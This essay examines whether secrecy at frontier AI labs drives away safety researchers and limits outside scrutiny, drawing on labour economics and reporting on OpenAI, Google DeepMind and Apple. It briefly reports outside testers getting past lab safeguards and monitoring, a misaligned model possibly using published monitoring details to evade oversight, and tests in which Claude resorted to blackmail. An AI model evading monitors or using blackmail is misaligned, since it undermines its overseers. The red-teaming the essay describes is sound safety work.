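# Does secrecy at frontier AI labs erode the talent and outside scrutiny that safety research needs?

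## What labs keep secret, and the argument that secrecy harms safety research

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) apply the term to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, sometimes with the code, according to Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Frontier labs now withhold a good deal more. Critics argue that this secrecy harms safety research because it puts off scientists who want to publish and leaves outsiders with less to check.

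Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure and limit the harm they can do, for example by testing whether a model will deceive the people supervising it. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. That count is a minimum because it covers only work the labs chose to release, and the amount of unreleased safety research is unknown.

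Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. *On closed door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it then made chatbots profitable and drew more money into capability research. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), people often count work as safety research simply because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, and companies have a public-relations motive to present capability gains as safety progress. This matters for selective disclosure, the practice of publishing some kinds of results, such as safety findings, while withholding others, because the lab itself has to decide which results count as safety.

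### Five things a lab can withhold

Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions" and noted that even the most open company of 2017 could have been more open, for instance by installing webcams so outsiders could listen in on research meetings. Five dimensions matter most for safety research.

A lab can withhold its methods, meaning the data, computing power, model design and training procedure behind a model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a Stanford CRFM project, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

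Labs can keep safety findings secret. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company does not publish most of its safety work.

It can withhold access to a model, so that outsiders cannot run it, test it or download it. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before it released the model, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

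A lab can withhold facts about internal deployment, which is its own use of a model, whether or not the public ever gets access. One such fact is the share of AI-written changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews, a figure Charnock and colleagues want labs to report. They point out that California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI touch on internal use, but neither specifies what a lab must disclose about it.

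Labs can also restrict what employees say. OpenAI once had staff sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. A commenter on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, another LessWrong post, observed that when such agreements bar well-informed people from complaining, the absence of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

A lab can be open on one of these and closed on another. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which is about as much access as a developer can give, but they scored only 32 and 26 out of 100 on the transparency index. Developers of such "open" models typically release the weights without the training code or a clear account of the training data, as Björkegren (2026) explains in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. Meta, which built its reputation in AI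 on open weights, issued no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

System cards, the reports on abilities, tests and risks that labs release with their models, often contain many test results but little detail on how the lab ran the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies ran an extensive range of evaluations on their main models but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

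### Why labs withhold

Labs usually justify secrecy with some mix of competition, security against theft, and information hazard, which is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. For example, OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to redact its disclosures "to protect intellectual property or safety".

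The most obvious reason for secrecy is competition. A description of how a lab uses its models internally can show a rival how to do the same, and even the news that a training run has started is commercially useful. Another reason is theft, which includes stealing a model's weights and distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Publication can also create information hazards, since an account of how to get around a model's safeguards helps people who want to do so. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might use published details of a lab's monitoring to evade it.

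Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked, among other things, whether labs would release models able to do AI research. Competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews as a reason to keep such models internal, and security or the spread of capabilities came up in six. Ten interviewees said that computing power is scarce and a lab may get more value from using the model for its own research than from selling access, a reason that has little to do with secrecy.

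A lot of safety work probably stays unpublished for even more mundane reasons. *On closed door AI safety research* suggests that most of it goes unpublished because papers take time to write and some results seem too small to merit one. The post gives this explanation with much less confidence than its claim that labs keep some safety research internal. An unpublished result therefore does not by itself show that anyone decided to hide it. Embarrassment is another reason for not publishing. One reader of the post complained that the press vilified Anthropic's model Claude after the company published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, although Anthropic was, in this reader's view, the only company openly publishing such research.

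### The argument in five premises

Different critics supply different parts of the case against secrecy. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Many able researchers value publishing enough to give up pay for it.
2. Frontier labs have restricted publishing.
3. So the labs lose safety researchers, repel them, or end up with a differently selected group.
4. Outsiders cannot check what they cannot see.
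5. Promises of openness weaken as capabilities rise.

The first three premises make up an argument about people, which fails if any of the three is false. The premise about outsiders is independent of that argument and could be true even if no researcher cared about publishing. The premise about promises is that whatever harm exists now will grow.

Economists can test the claim about pay by measuring a compensating differential, the difference in pay that offsets a good or bad feature of a job. Night shifts, for example, pay more than day shifts. The price of publishing is the extra pay a given researcher would need to take an otherwise equal job that forbids publishing. If someone would accept $400,000 from a lab that lets its staff publish but would want $450,000 from an identical lab that does not, that person's price of publishing is $50,000. The best evidence would come from researchers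 who hold several offers at once, some with the right to publish and some without, and wage studies of scientists have looked for this evidence. The claim would be doubtful if open jobs paid no less than closed ones of the same quality, or if only weaker researchers accepted lower pay in order to publish.

How easily a lab can make up for restricting publication depends partly on why its researchers want to publish. Some have what economists call a taste for science, meaning that they like publishing, peer recognition and choosing their own problems, apart from any effect on pay. Bostrom stressed the more self-interested motive of showing one's skill to future employers, which he thought was probably strongest among the most capable young people because they have the most to gain from it. A lab that allows no papers can still satisfy that motive if a year or two on its staff impresses employers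 just as much. A taste for science is harder to satisfy that way, though a lab can still offer enough pay to outweigh it.

Good evidence on whether labs have restricted publishing would be their rules on which results staff may publish, when, and with whose approval, from before and after a change, or consistent accounts from people who worked under those rules. The transparency index is weak evidence, although its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It measures what companies disclose about their products, not what their scientists may publish, and its organisers made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025. Much of the high 2024 score also came from companies writing new disclosures at the organisers' request, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report then fell from 74% to 30%. The claim that labs have restricted publishing would fail if they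 still published as large a share of their finished safety research as before. That share is hard to establish because outsiders can count published papers but not finished work that was never published.

Restricting publication doesn't necessarily cost a lab researchers, because the lab can pay them more. In the example above, a closed lab that offers an extra $100,000 gets its researcher. To confirm that restrictions drive safety researchers away, we would need to see them leave or turn down offers more often after a lab tightens its rules than at labs that did not tighten, and name publishing as a reason. The known details of prominent moves point to other motives. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for Anthropic, and described researchers drawn by very large offers or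 by equity ahead of possible stock-market listings. People who move from one frontier lab to another are not fleeing lab secrecy in general. But these are star researchers, and safety researchers as a group may want different things. At least one investor is betting that openness attracts people. The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was urging academics to stay out of Big Tech and publish openly, though this is little evidence of how many will do so.

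A closed lab may fill every post and still end up with different staff from those an open lab would have hired, which is harder to notice than a loss of staff. If it offers everyone the same pay premium, it will hire people willing to give up publishing for that amount and miss those who would want more. The people who care most about publishing may also be the quickest to raise a concern in public, but this is a guess. Testing it would require comparing the people who accepted offers with those who declined, because headcounts would not show the difference.

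Outsiders cannot check what they cannot see, but a lab can show things to some outsiders without showing them to everyone. External scrutiny means that people a lab does not employ check its models, methods or safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the way companies build, evaluate and safeguard frontier systems as largely opaque to outsiders. It proposes verification by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information, which does not require publication. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They also report that government testers in Britain and the United States, given non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, found ways round them, which the companies then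 used to strengthen the safeguards. Outsiders found faults in these cases once they had access, which supports the premise that scrutiny depends on access. The cases also weaken the argument for publication in particular, because an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer with access inside a lab close to that of an employee, may see more than any reader of a paper.

Critics of secrecy reply that a handful of reviewers cannot replace a whole research field. AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that if a lab builds an AI as capable as the best human experts, only a few dozen people will have the job of working out whether it is trustworthy. The essay proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a lab still uses internally, and estimates that this kind of openness would bring 10 to 1,000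 times more brainpower to the problem. These numbers are rough guesses, but researchers could test whether many people with limited access find faults that a few people with deep access miss.

The premise about promises concerns staged openness, a declared plan to share research or models openly at first, then share less or add conditions as capabilities rise. In an early example, its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. A later fall in publishing is therefore consistent with the plan. The fair test is whether OpenAI shared more safety research as it published less of its other work.

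Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expect more secrecy. Of the 25, 17 thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve the models best at coding and AI research for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked what labs will do with a model that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected labs to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend. The sample is small and came from 182 invitations. In ten interviews, participants also described a strong pressure to release models, because labs need revenue and investors and can't attract either with a model nobody can buy. If a lab's models grew much stronger and it still disclosed as much as before, that would count against the premise.

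### Losing researchers and moving them

People who worry about secrecy often conflate two complaints, that it reduces the amount of safety talent and that it moves that talent inside labs, where outsiders can't see the work. These are different harms, and the same researcher can't be an example of both, because someone who does safety research in secret is still doing safety research.

If a safety researcher turns down a closed lab because of its publication policy and leaves the field, safety research loses a person. If the researcher joins a university or nonprofit instead, the field stays the same size and outside scrutiny gains someone. A researcher who accepts the lab's offer and stops publishing also leaves the size of the field unchanged, and may do better work with stronger models and more computing power, but outsiders can no longer check that work or build on it. So the more safety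 researchers refuse to join labs because of secrecy, the fewer end up doing work that outsiders cannot see. Secrecy can still reduce both talent and outside scrutiny across the field if people who care little about publishing join the labs while some of those who care a lot leave safety research. Researchers who stay outside may also achieve less than their number would lead one to expect, because they cannot study models they cannot access.

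Showing that the field has lost safety researchers requires counting them everywhere, inside and outside the labs. A fall in one lab's headcount or in the number of published papers isn't enough, because either could also result from researchers moving. Showing that researchers have moved requires evidence of where they work, and of how much of their output others can examine.

Relocation has drawbacks even if nobody leaves the field. *On closed door AI safety research* lists two. Teams at different labs, and researchers outside them, spend time and money repeating each other's unpublished work, and one lab may push capabilities forward without a safety technique that another lab has kept to itself. The post acknowledges that some repetition is useful, because a second team with a different set-up can confirm or correct a result. It also reports a former OpenAI employee's view that breakthroughs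 tend to "diffuse around informally". This may help labs in the same city, but they are unlikely to reach developers in China.

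## What researchers give up in order to publish

The best-known evidence that scientists accept lower pay to publish comes from young biologists in the late 1990s. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers each had received and estimated that firms that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less. Other economists have since built theories of research on this result. But the estimate relies on about ten offers from employers that barred publishing, and a later survey found that many scientists headed for industry would give up publishing without extra pay.

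### Why an open employer might pay less, or more

Scientists who value publishing will accept lower pay to do it, so a firm that lets them publish can hire them for less than a rival that doesn't. Stern calls this compensating differential the preference effect.

Publishing may also make the firm more productive. Its scientists hear about discoveries earlier if they go to conferences, referee papers and write with university researchers, so economists have called publishing a "ticket of admission" to outside science. If openness earns the firm more money, its scientists can bargain for a share, so open firms may pay more. Stern calls this the productivity effect, but he also quotes a drug-industry executive who thought publishing wasted time that staff could spend looking for new drugs.

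Stern's model combines the two effects in one equation:

wage = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α)S

Here S is 1 at a firm that lets its scientists publish and 0 at a firm that doesn't, γ is the scientist's ability, and γβ₀ is what that scientist would earn at a closed firm. Openness gains the firm γβ, of which the scientist captures a share φ, and is worth γα to the scientist. An open firm pays less than a closed one whenever α is larger than φβ. If publishing makes a researcher worth $60,000 a year more to a lab, and the researcher can bargain for a third of that and values publishing at $50,000, an open lab will pay $30,000 less than a closed one, which is the $50,000 minus the researcher's $20,000 share of the gain.

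If firms also profit when their scientists publish, the pay gap between open and closed firms understates how much scientists value publishing. Even equal pay would not prove that scientists are indifferent to publishing, because open firms' willingness to pay more might offset scientists' willingness to accept less.

Differences in ability make the gap even harder to measure. Whoever makes a discovery first gets most of the credit, so the right to publish is worth most to the best scientists, and their employers gain most from allowing it. The best scientists also earn more wherever they work. For example, a strong researcher might earn $500,000 at an open lab when she could have earned $600,000 at a closed one, where a weaker researcher earns $450,000. Comparing the two researchers' salaries would suggest that open labs pay $50,000 more, even though the strong researcher is giving up $100,000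 to publish.

Economists had tried to get round this problem by following people who changed jobs, but job changers are unusual, since many were badly matched to their old employer or had just acquired a skill that the market wanted. Stern instead compared the job offers held by people finishing their training, who often have several at once. If a biologist has one offer from a firm that allows publishing and another from a firm that forbids it, the biologist's ability cannot explain the difference between the salaries.

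### Stern's biologists

Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed PhD biologists who wanted a permanent research job and would consider employers outside universities. He reached them through two job fairs, a website where biologists posted résumés, and four American research institutions where their postdoctoral funding was running out. He collected data on 223 offers to 107 people. He then dropped offers for other kinds of work, such as management consulting, and everyone with only one offer. That left 66 people with 166 offers, of which 123 had enough information for the salary analysis. The average salary offered was about $62,000.

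Across different people, permission to publish had almost no relation to pay, with a coefficient of 0.03 that was far too small to distinguish from zero. Among offers made to the same person, the coefficient was −0.27. Stern measured salary in natural logarithms, so −0.27 means that the open job paid about 24% less than the closed one, or equivalently that the closed job paid about 31% more. At that rate, an open job at $300,000 corresponds to a closed job at about $393,000. Stern rounds the result to 25% and calls it a discount at open firms in one place and a premium at closed firms in another, which are slightly different quantities.

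The table applies each of his main estimates to the same $300,000 job. The standard error shows how far chance could easily have moved an estimate, and researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance.

| Comparison | Coefficient (standard error) | Closed-job salary implied by an open job at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Across different people | 0.03 (0.18) | $291,000 |
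| Same person, no other controls | −0.27 (0.11) | $393,000 |
| Same person, controlling for promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 (0.10) | $381,000 |
| Same person, also controlling for type of employer | −0.18 (0.10) | $359,000 |
| Same person and controls, university and postdoctoral jobs and medical centers excluded | −0.14 (0.08) | $345,000 |

The estimate shrinks by almost half, from −0.27 to −0.14 in the last row of the table. Some of the −0.27 reflects differences between universities and companies other than their rules on publishing. The −0.14 is more relevant to a researcher choosing between two companies, and it is only marginally significant. Even the −0.27 is imprecise, since its usual margin of error covers closed salaries from about $317,000 to about $488,000.

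The headline figure is imprecise because few employers in the sample forbade publishing. Biologists reported the publishing rule for 116 offers, and 91% of those allowed publishing, which leaves about ten that did not. The figure comes from comparing offers made to the same person, so it depends only on people who had at least one offer of each kind, at most about ten people. If two or three of the offers that forbade publishing were generous for some unrelated reason, the result could change a lot.

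The biologists may also have cared more about continuing their projects than about publishing them. Stern asked whether each job would let them continue their existing research, and jobs that did paid less too, with a coefficient of −0.25 before other controls. When he put several job features into one regression, the coefficient on permission to publish shrank to −0.06, well within the range of chance, while the one on continuing existing research was −0.17. An AI lab could forbid papers and still let people choose their own questions, and Stern's data don't give a reliable estimate of how much that lab would have to pay.

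The survey has stronger evidence that biologists gave up some pay for a more scientific job than for any particular price on permission to publish. Biologists rated how strongly each employer encouraged publishing on a five-point scale, and these ratings varied much more between offers than permission to publish did. Outside universities and medical centers, pay fell by about 5% for each extra point, or about 20% from the bottom of the scale to the top. Of the 53 people who ranked their offers, only 16 ranked their best-paid offer first for freedom to choose projects.

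The 2004 journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* reaches the same conclusion and repeats that it depends on comparing offers to the same person. In *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes on the article, Williams (2015) reports a sample of 164 offers to 66 people and an estimate with controls of −0.19, which would put the matching closed salary at about $363,000. Azoulay (2024), in *Open Science as an Economic Institution*, reports that the main salary regression used 121 offers to 52 people. Stern also checked two assumptions behind the method in the journal version. Williams reports that people with one offer had received much the same kinds of offer as people with several, and that accepted offers resembled rejected ones. These checks make it less likely that Stern sampled an unusual group of biologists or counted offers that nobody took seriously, but they don't add any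 closed offers.

### Researchers put very different prices on publishing

Stern's model assumes that scientists differ in ability but share the same tastes. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs, and found that their tastes differ enormously. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would give it up for free.

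In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach explain how they measured what researchers would give up to publish in an earlier sample of 1,400 junior life scientists. They asked for the lowest salary each person would accept at industrial research jobs that differed only in their rules on publishing. The difference between the answers is that person's price of publishing. This method shows how the price varies from person to person, whereas Stern could estimate only an average. But the jobs were hypothetical, so people could exaggerate how much salary they would turn down without losing a real offer. Some of the life scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden, so their price may have been negative.

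This spread changes what a closed lab has to pay. Suppose 100 qualified people apply and 35 of them would give up publishing for no extra pay. A lab with 30 posts to fill needs no premium. A lab with 60 posts that pays everyone alike has to offer enough to attract the person who requires the 60th-lowest premium, which is more than most of the others would have accepted. The premium therefore depends on the number of closed jobs as well as on researchers' preferences.

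By that logic Stern should have found little or no premium, since fewer than one in ten of his offers barred publishing and there should have been enough biologists who didn't mind to take them. Perhaps his respondents cared more about publishing than the average candidate bound for industry, because they had stayed on for postdoctoral research and many were still considering university jobs. Or the closed firms may have wanted particular people and had to outbid open rivals for them. Those ten or so offers may also have been high for reasons unrelated to publishing.

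A closed lab that hires only people who don't care about publishing may miss out on some of the more able researchers. Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those who had trained at top-tier institutions, wanted more extra pay to give up publishing. These candidates also wanted higher salaries when publishing was allowed. In their 2011 working paper, based on the sample of life scientists, they had reported that able scientists cost no less than others at a firm that lets them publish, and more at a firm that doesn't. On either account, an open firm shouldn't expect to hire the best people cheaply, but it avoids the extra premium that a closed firm would have to pay them.

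The survey doesn't quite support their further claim that firms seeking top scientists are unlikely to succeed without offering the chance to publish. A rich enough employer can make up for the restriction with higher pay. Only people who would refuse at any salary are out of reach, and hypothetical questions probably exaggerate their number. The measure of ability is also weak, since it partly reflects how highly people think of themselves. Still, a closed lab will probably hire fewer of the strongest candidates than an open lab offering the same salary.

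The price of publishing was also higher among candidates who cared about peer recognition and contributing to society, and lower among those who cared more about money. Many people presumably go into AI safety to benefit society, which might make them unusually expensive for a closed lab to hire. But the effect could easily be the reverse, because a safety researcher who thinks the most useful work happens inside a frontier lab, on models nobody else can study, may regard unpublished work there as the larger contribution.

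### Publishing for its own sake and publishing to get the next job

A biologist who accepts less money in order to publish may enjoy taking part in science, or may be investing in a better-paid job later. A researcher who turns down the $393,000 closed job for the $300,000 open one and stays two years gives up $186,000. If the resulting papers raise the researcher's pay by $50,000 a year in the next job, the researcher recovers that money in under four years there, even without getting any pleasure from publishing.

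Stern tried to separate these motives by controlling for how much people thought each job would advance their careers when he analyzed how they ranked their offers. Jobs with more scientific freedom still ranked lower on pay. He also argued that career motives alone can't explain why scientists care so much about credit, since their incomes rise rather little over a career and prizes such as the Nobel come very late. But Williams writes that nothing in the 2004 article rules out career concerns, and Azoulay lists them alongside intrinsic preferences as a source of the preference effect. Stern himself gave a career explanation in an interview with MIT's news office. He put the discount at 20 to 25 percent and said that a firm has to pay a large premium if it stops a scientist from "letting everybody know you're a good scientist" (Dizikes, 2012, *Putting lab life under the lens*).

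The two motives lead to different behavior after hiring. Sauermann and Roach point out that a firm can keep paying less to people who value open science for itself. Those who publish to impress other employers may ask for a raise or leave once their papers are out. An open lab staffed by them would have a cheap workforce for a few years and then have to match outside offers.

Scientists' motives for publishing also affect how easily money can replace it. According to *The Price of Silence*, those who valued papers mainly as a way to get better jobs and pay asked for a smaller premium to give them up than those who wanted to advance knowledge. This makes sense, because higher pay now can replace the future pay that papers would bring, but it offers nothing comparable to scientists who want other people to use their results. The desire for peer recognition falls somewhere between these two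 motives, and Sauermann and Roach suggest that patents might supply some of that recognition.

Stern recorded offers at a single moment, so we can't tell from his data which motive dominates. It would help to follow the same people for several years and see whether those who accepted lower pay so they could publish earned more later.

### When an employer gains from giving way

Besides pay, a lab has to weigh what it would lose by letting its researchers do as they like. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, model this choice. In their model, a scientist in academia chooses what to work on, while a firm can order its scientists to work on whatever is most likely to lead to a product. The model assumes that scientists dislike taking such orders and demand higher pay in return, and the paper cites Stern's result in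 support.

The simplest case has one scientist and one stage of research. Let p be the chance that the scientist succeeds when working on the useful project, and V the value of success. Let q be the chance that the scientist would choose that project anyway, R the basic wage, and z the extra pay that would make up for doing unwanted work. A university pays R and gets progress only if the scientist chooses the useful project, so its expected gain is qpV − R. A firm can assign the scientist to the useful project but must raise the wage by (1 − q)z to cover the chance that the work is unwanted, so its expected gain is pV − R − (1 − q)z. The firm does better when (1 − q)pV is greater than (1 − q)z, so control over the choice of project is worth paying for whenever pV is greater than z.

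Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that would be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. At the last stage, wages are small compared with that value, so the firm should control the work. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will succeed, which makes success at that stage worth about $10 million. If scientists cost $200,000 a year in a firm and $100,000 in a university, it may then be better to leave them free, depending on p, one scientist's chance of success. If scientists would choose the useful project half the time, these salaries imply a z of $200,000, and freedom is better at the first stage only if p is below 2%. At the last stage, p would have to be below 0.002%.

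As Williams summarizes the result, firms should take over research earlier when the final product is worth more or when scientists mind less being told what to work on. That fits AI, where commercial value has risen quickly. But the model is about who chooses the projects. Its scientists care about what they work on, and publication enters only because universities release results they have not sold. The model therefore doesn't directly explain why a lab would forbid a paper on finished work.

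One extension of the model is more relevant to safety research. Suppose an idea could lead to an applied project two stages from a payoff and a more basic project five stages away. Both might be worth doing at university wages, and the basic one might even be worth more. But a firm pays higher wages, which can make the basic project unprofitable, so the firm puts all its scientists on the applied one. A lab could neglect safety research with no near-term commercial use for the same reason, unless its managers value safety for other reasons. This is an analogy, since Aghion and colleagues were thinking mainly of biotechnology.

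*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models how a firm and a scientist bargain over what happens to a project's results. They can keep the results secret, publish them, patent them, or both publish and patent them. The scientist wants to publish, and the firm worries that competitors will use what they read.

Suppose a paper is worth $50,000 to the scientist and would cost the firm $200,000 in lost advantage. Both do better if the firm keeps the result secret and pays the scientist something over $50,000. If a patent would stop most of the copying and cut the firm's loss to $20,000, both do better if the scientist publishes and accepts lower pay in return. A patent also makes some of the knowledge public, so a paper that covers the same material gives away little more.

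This helps explain why open science is most common in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. If a taste for science were all that mattered, firms would publish most in industries with weak patents, where they have little protection to lose and could save on wages. Gans and colleagues conclude that stronger patent protection is likely to make firms more open. The journal version, *Contracting over the disclosure of scientific knowledge*, more cautiously discusses when stronger protection "might" do so.

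Under the model, whether a frontier lab should allow a paper depends on how much the lab would lose by publishing it. A patent on a training method may be hard to enforce, because a rival could use the method in its own data center without outsiders noticing. In that case, the lab has good reason to pay researchers more to keep capability research secret. A paper on how to test a model for deception may give away much less, so the same lab could allow it and pay its researchers less in return. But labs may not be able to separate the two cleanly, since safety research and capability research overlap.

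### From biologists to AI researchers

None of these studies estimates what researchers at frontier AI labs give up in order to publish. Stern left open whether his result held for a wider sample of biologists or for other sciences.

It is unclear whether to apply Stern's estimate to frontier lab researchers as a percentage of pay or as a fixed sum. The $393,000 in the earlier example is based on the assumption that researchers will give up the same share of their pay at any income. The same coefficient applied to the average salary in Stern's study, $62,000, gives about $19,000 a year in the money of the time. If publishing is worth a fixed amount to people, a frontier lab could cover that with a small part of a typical package. If people spend more on what they enjoy as they get richer, the amount they would give up to publish rises with their pay, and the percentage is the better guide.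 In Stern's model, the value of publishing grows with ability, which favors the percentage, but he assumed this and did not test it at high incomes.

Stern also had only rough information on pay beyond the starting salary. He knew whether an offer included stock options but not what they were worth. Equity can matter more than salary for an AI researcher, so comparing salaries alone could badly misjudge how much pay researchers give up to publish.

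Savings on wages may matter less to an AI lab than to a drug company. Stern calculated that an open firm paying 20% less could hire nearly 15% more scientists if salaries made up two-thirds of its research spending. A lab that spent a quarter of its research budget on salaries and most of the rest on computing power would save only 5% of that budget by paying 20% less. Such a lab can afford to be secretive even if its researchers care about publishing as much as the biologists did.

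Closed jobs were also rare in Stern's sample, so anyone who disliked secrecy could easily work elsewhere. If most of the labs with the strongest models restrict publishing, they have to recruit well beyond the people who don't care about publishing, which should push the pay premium up. But researchers who want to work on those models then have few open alternatives, which weakens their bargaining position and should push the premium down. Which effect is stronger depends on the quality of jobs at universities, nonprofits and more open companies.

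AI researchers may also see secrecy itself differently. Someone who thinks publishing a result would help people misuse a model might not want to publish it, and would need no extra pay to keep quiet. The same person might want much higher pay to keep quiet about evidence that a model is unsafe. A single estimate of how much pay researchers would give up to publish would average over papers that a safety researcher would take a pay cut to release and ones they would rather keep secret.

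The finding that researchers differ widely seems most likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on exact salaries. Some very good AI researchers will probably accept secrecy for little or no extra pay, while others will want a lot of money or refuse. Stern's method could be used to measure this directly, by surveying AI safety researchers who hold several job offers and recording each offer's full value, publication policy, freedom to choose projects, and access to models and computing power. The hard part would be finding enough people with both an open and a closed offer for otherwise similar work. If every open offer comes from a university or nonprofit and every closed one from a frontier lab, the comparison can't separate the effect of the right to publish from that of other differences between those employers.

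## How the labs' publication rules changed

OpenAI, Google and Meta have become more secretive about their AI research since 2023. OpenAI stopped describing how it builds its main models, and scientists at Google and Meta have told reporters that they need more approvals to publish. Anthropic has published little capability research from the start. It is much less clear whether the labs also publish less safety research, because the available counts don't track each lab's safety and capability papers year by year.

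### Apple allowed papers in order to recruit

Apple, by contrast, loosened its rules in 2016. Until then it had banned its AI researchers from publishing so that it could keep secret anything it might later put in a product. Fortune (2016) reported that the ban made some people doubt whether Apple was at the cutting edge and hurt its ability to attract top talent.

In December 2016 Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined Apple that October to direct its AI research, told a conference in Barcelona that Apple's researchers could now publish and work with academics, according to domain-b's *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (2016). Apple wanted to attract and retain AI researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). A month earlier Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI director, had said that Apple's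 secrecy could make it harder to hire the best people. Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* quotes him saying that Facebook recruited researchers partly by offering them the freedom to publish.

At least one rich employer, Apple, decided that banning papers hurt its recruitment more than secrecy helped it. But Apple was competing for researchers with Google and Facebook, which already let their staff publish. A frontier lab that restricts publishing today competes mostly with other labs that do the same, so it probably loses fewer candidates than Apple did. Apple's announcement also doesn't show how many researchers joined because of the change.

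### OpenAI and Anthropic keep their methods to themselves

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the collections of text used to train it. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, omits the model's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power used, the training data and the training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and the safety implications of large models.

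OpenAI did publish GPT-4's test scores and a system card on its risks. Readers could learn how the model behaved in OpenAI's tests but had little information about why. For example, an outside researcher might find that a model flatters its users. Without knowing the training data and method, the researcher can't easily tell whether the model learned this from its training text or from people who rewarded flattering answers.

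Other companies now withhold much the same information. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* notes that frontier labs have stopped reporting how many parameters their models have. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power a lab used for training, but they can learn little about the training method from that estimate.

Anthropic was never very open about capability research, so it didn't have to tighten its rules. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it wrote that it generally doesn't publish such work because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It does publish a lot of safety research. Withholding capability research also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, so we can't tell from the policy alone whether safety or protecting those secrets matters more to the company.

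### Google tightened its rules at least twice

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the model design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model. In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, the *Washington Post* reported that May.

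The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had made publishing even harder. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

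DeepMind reportedly refused to release some papers. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of models, and papers in which Gemini compared badly with its competitors. DeepMind also withheld research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The *Financial Times* described one such paper, on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, which DeepMind had reportedly blocked for fear that it would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to the lab disputed this and told the newspaper that DeepMind doesn't block papers on security flaws, but publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem.

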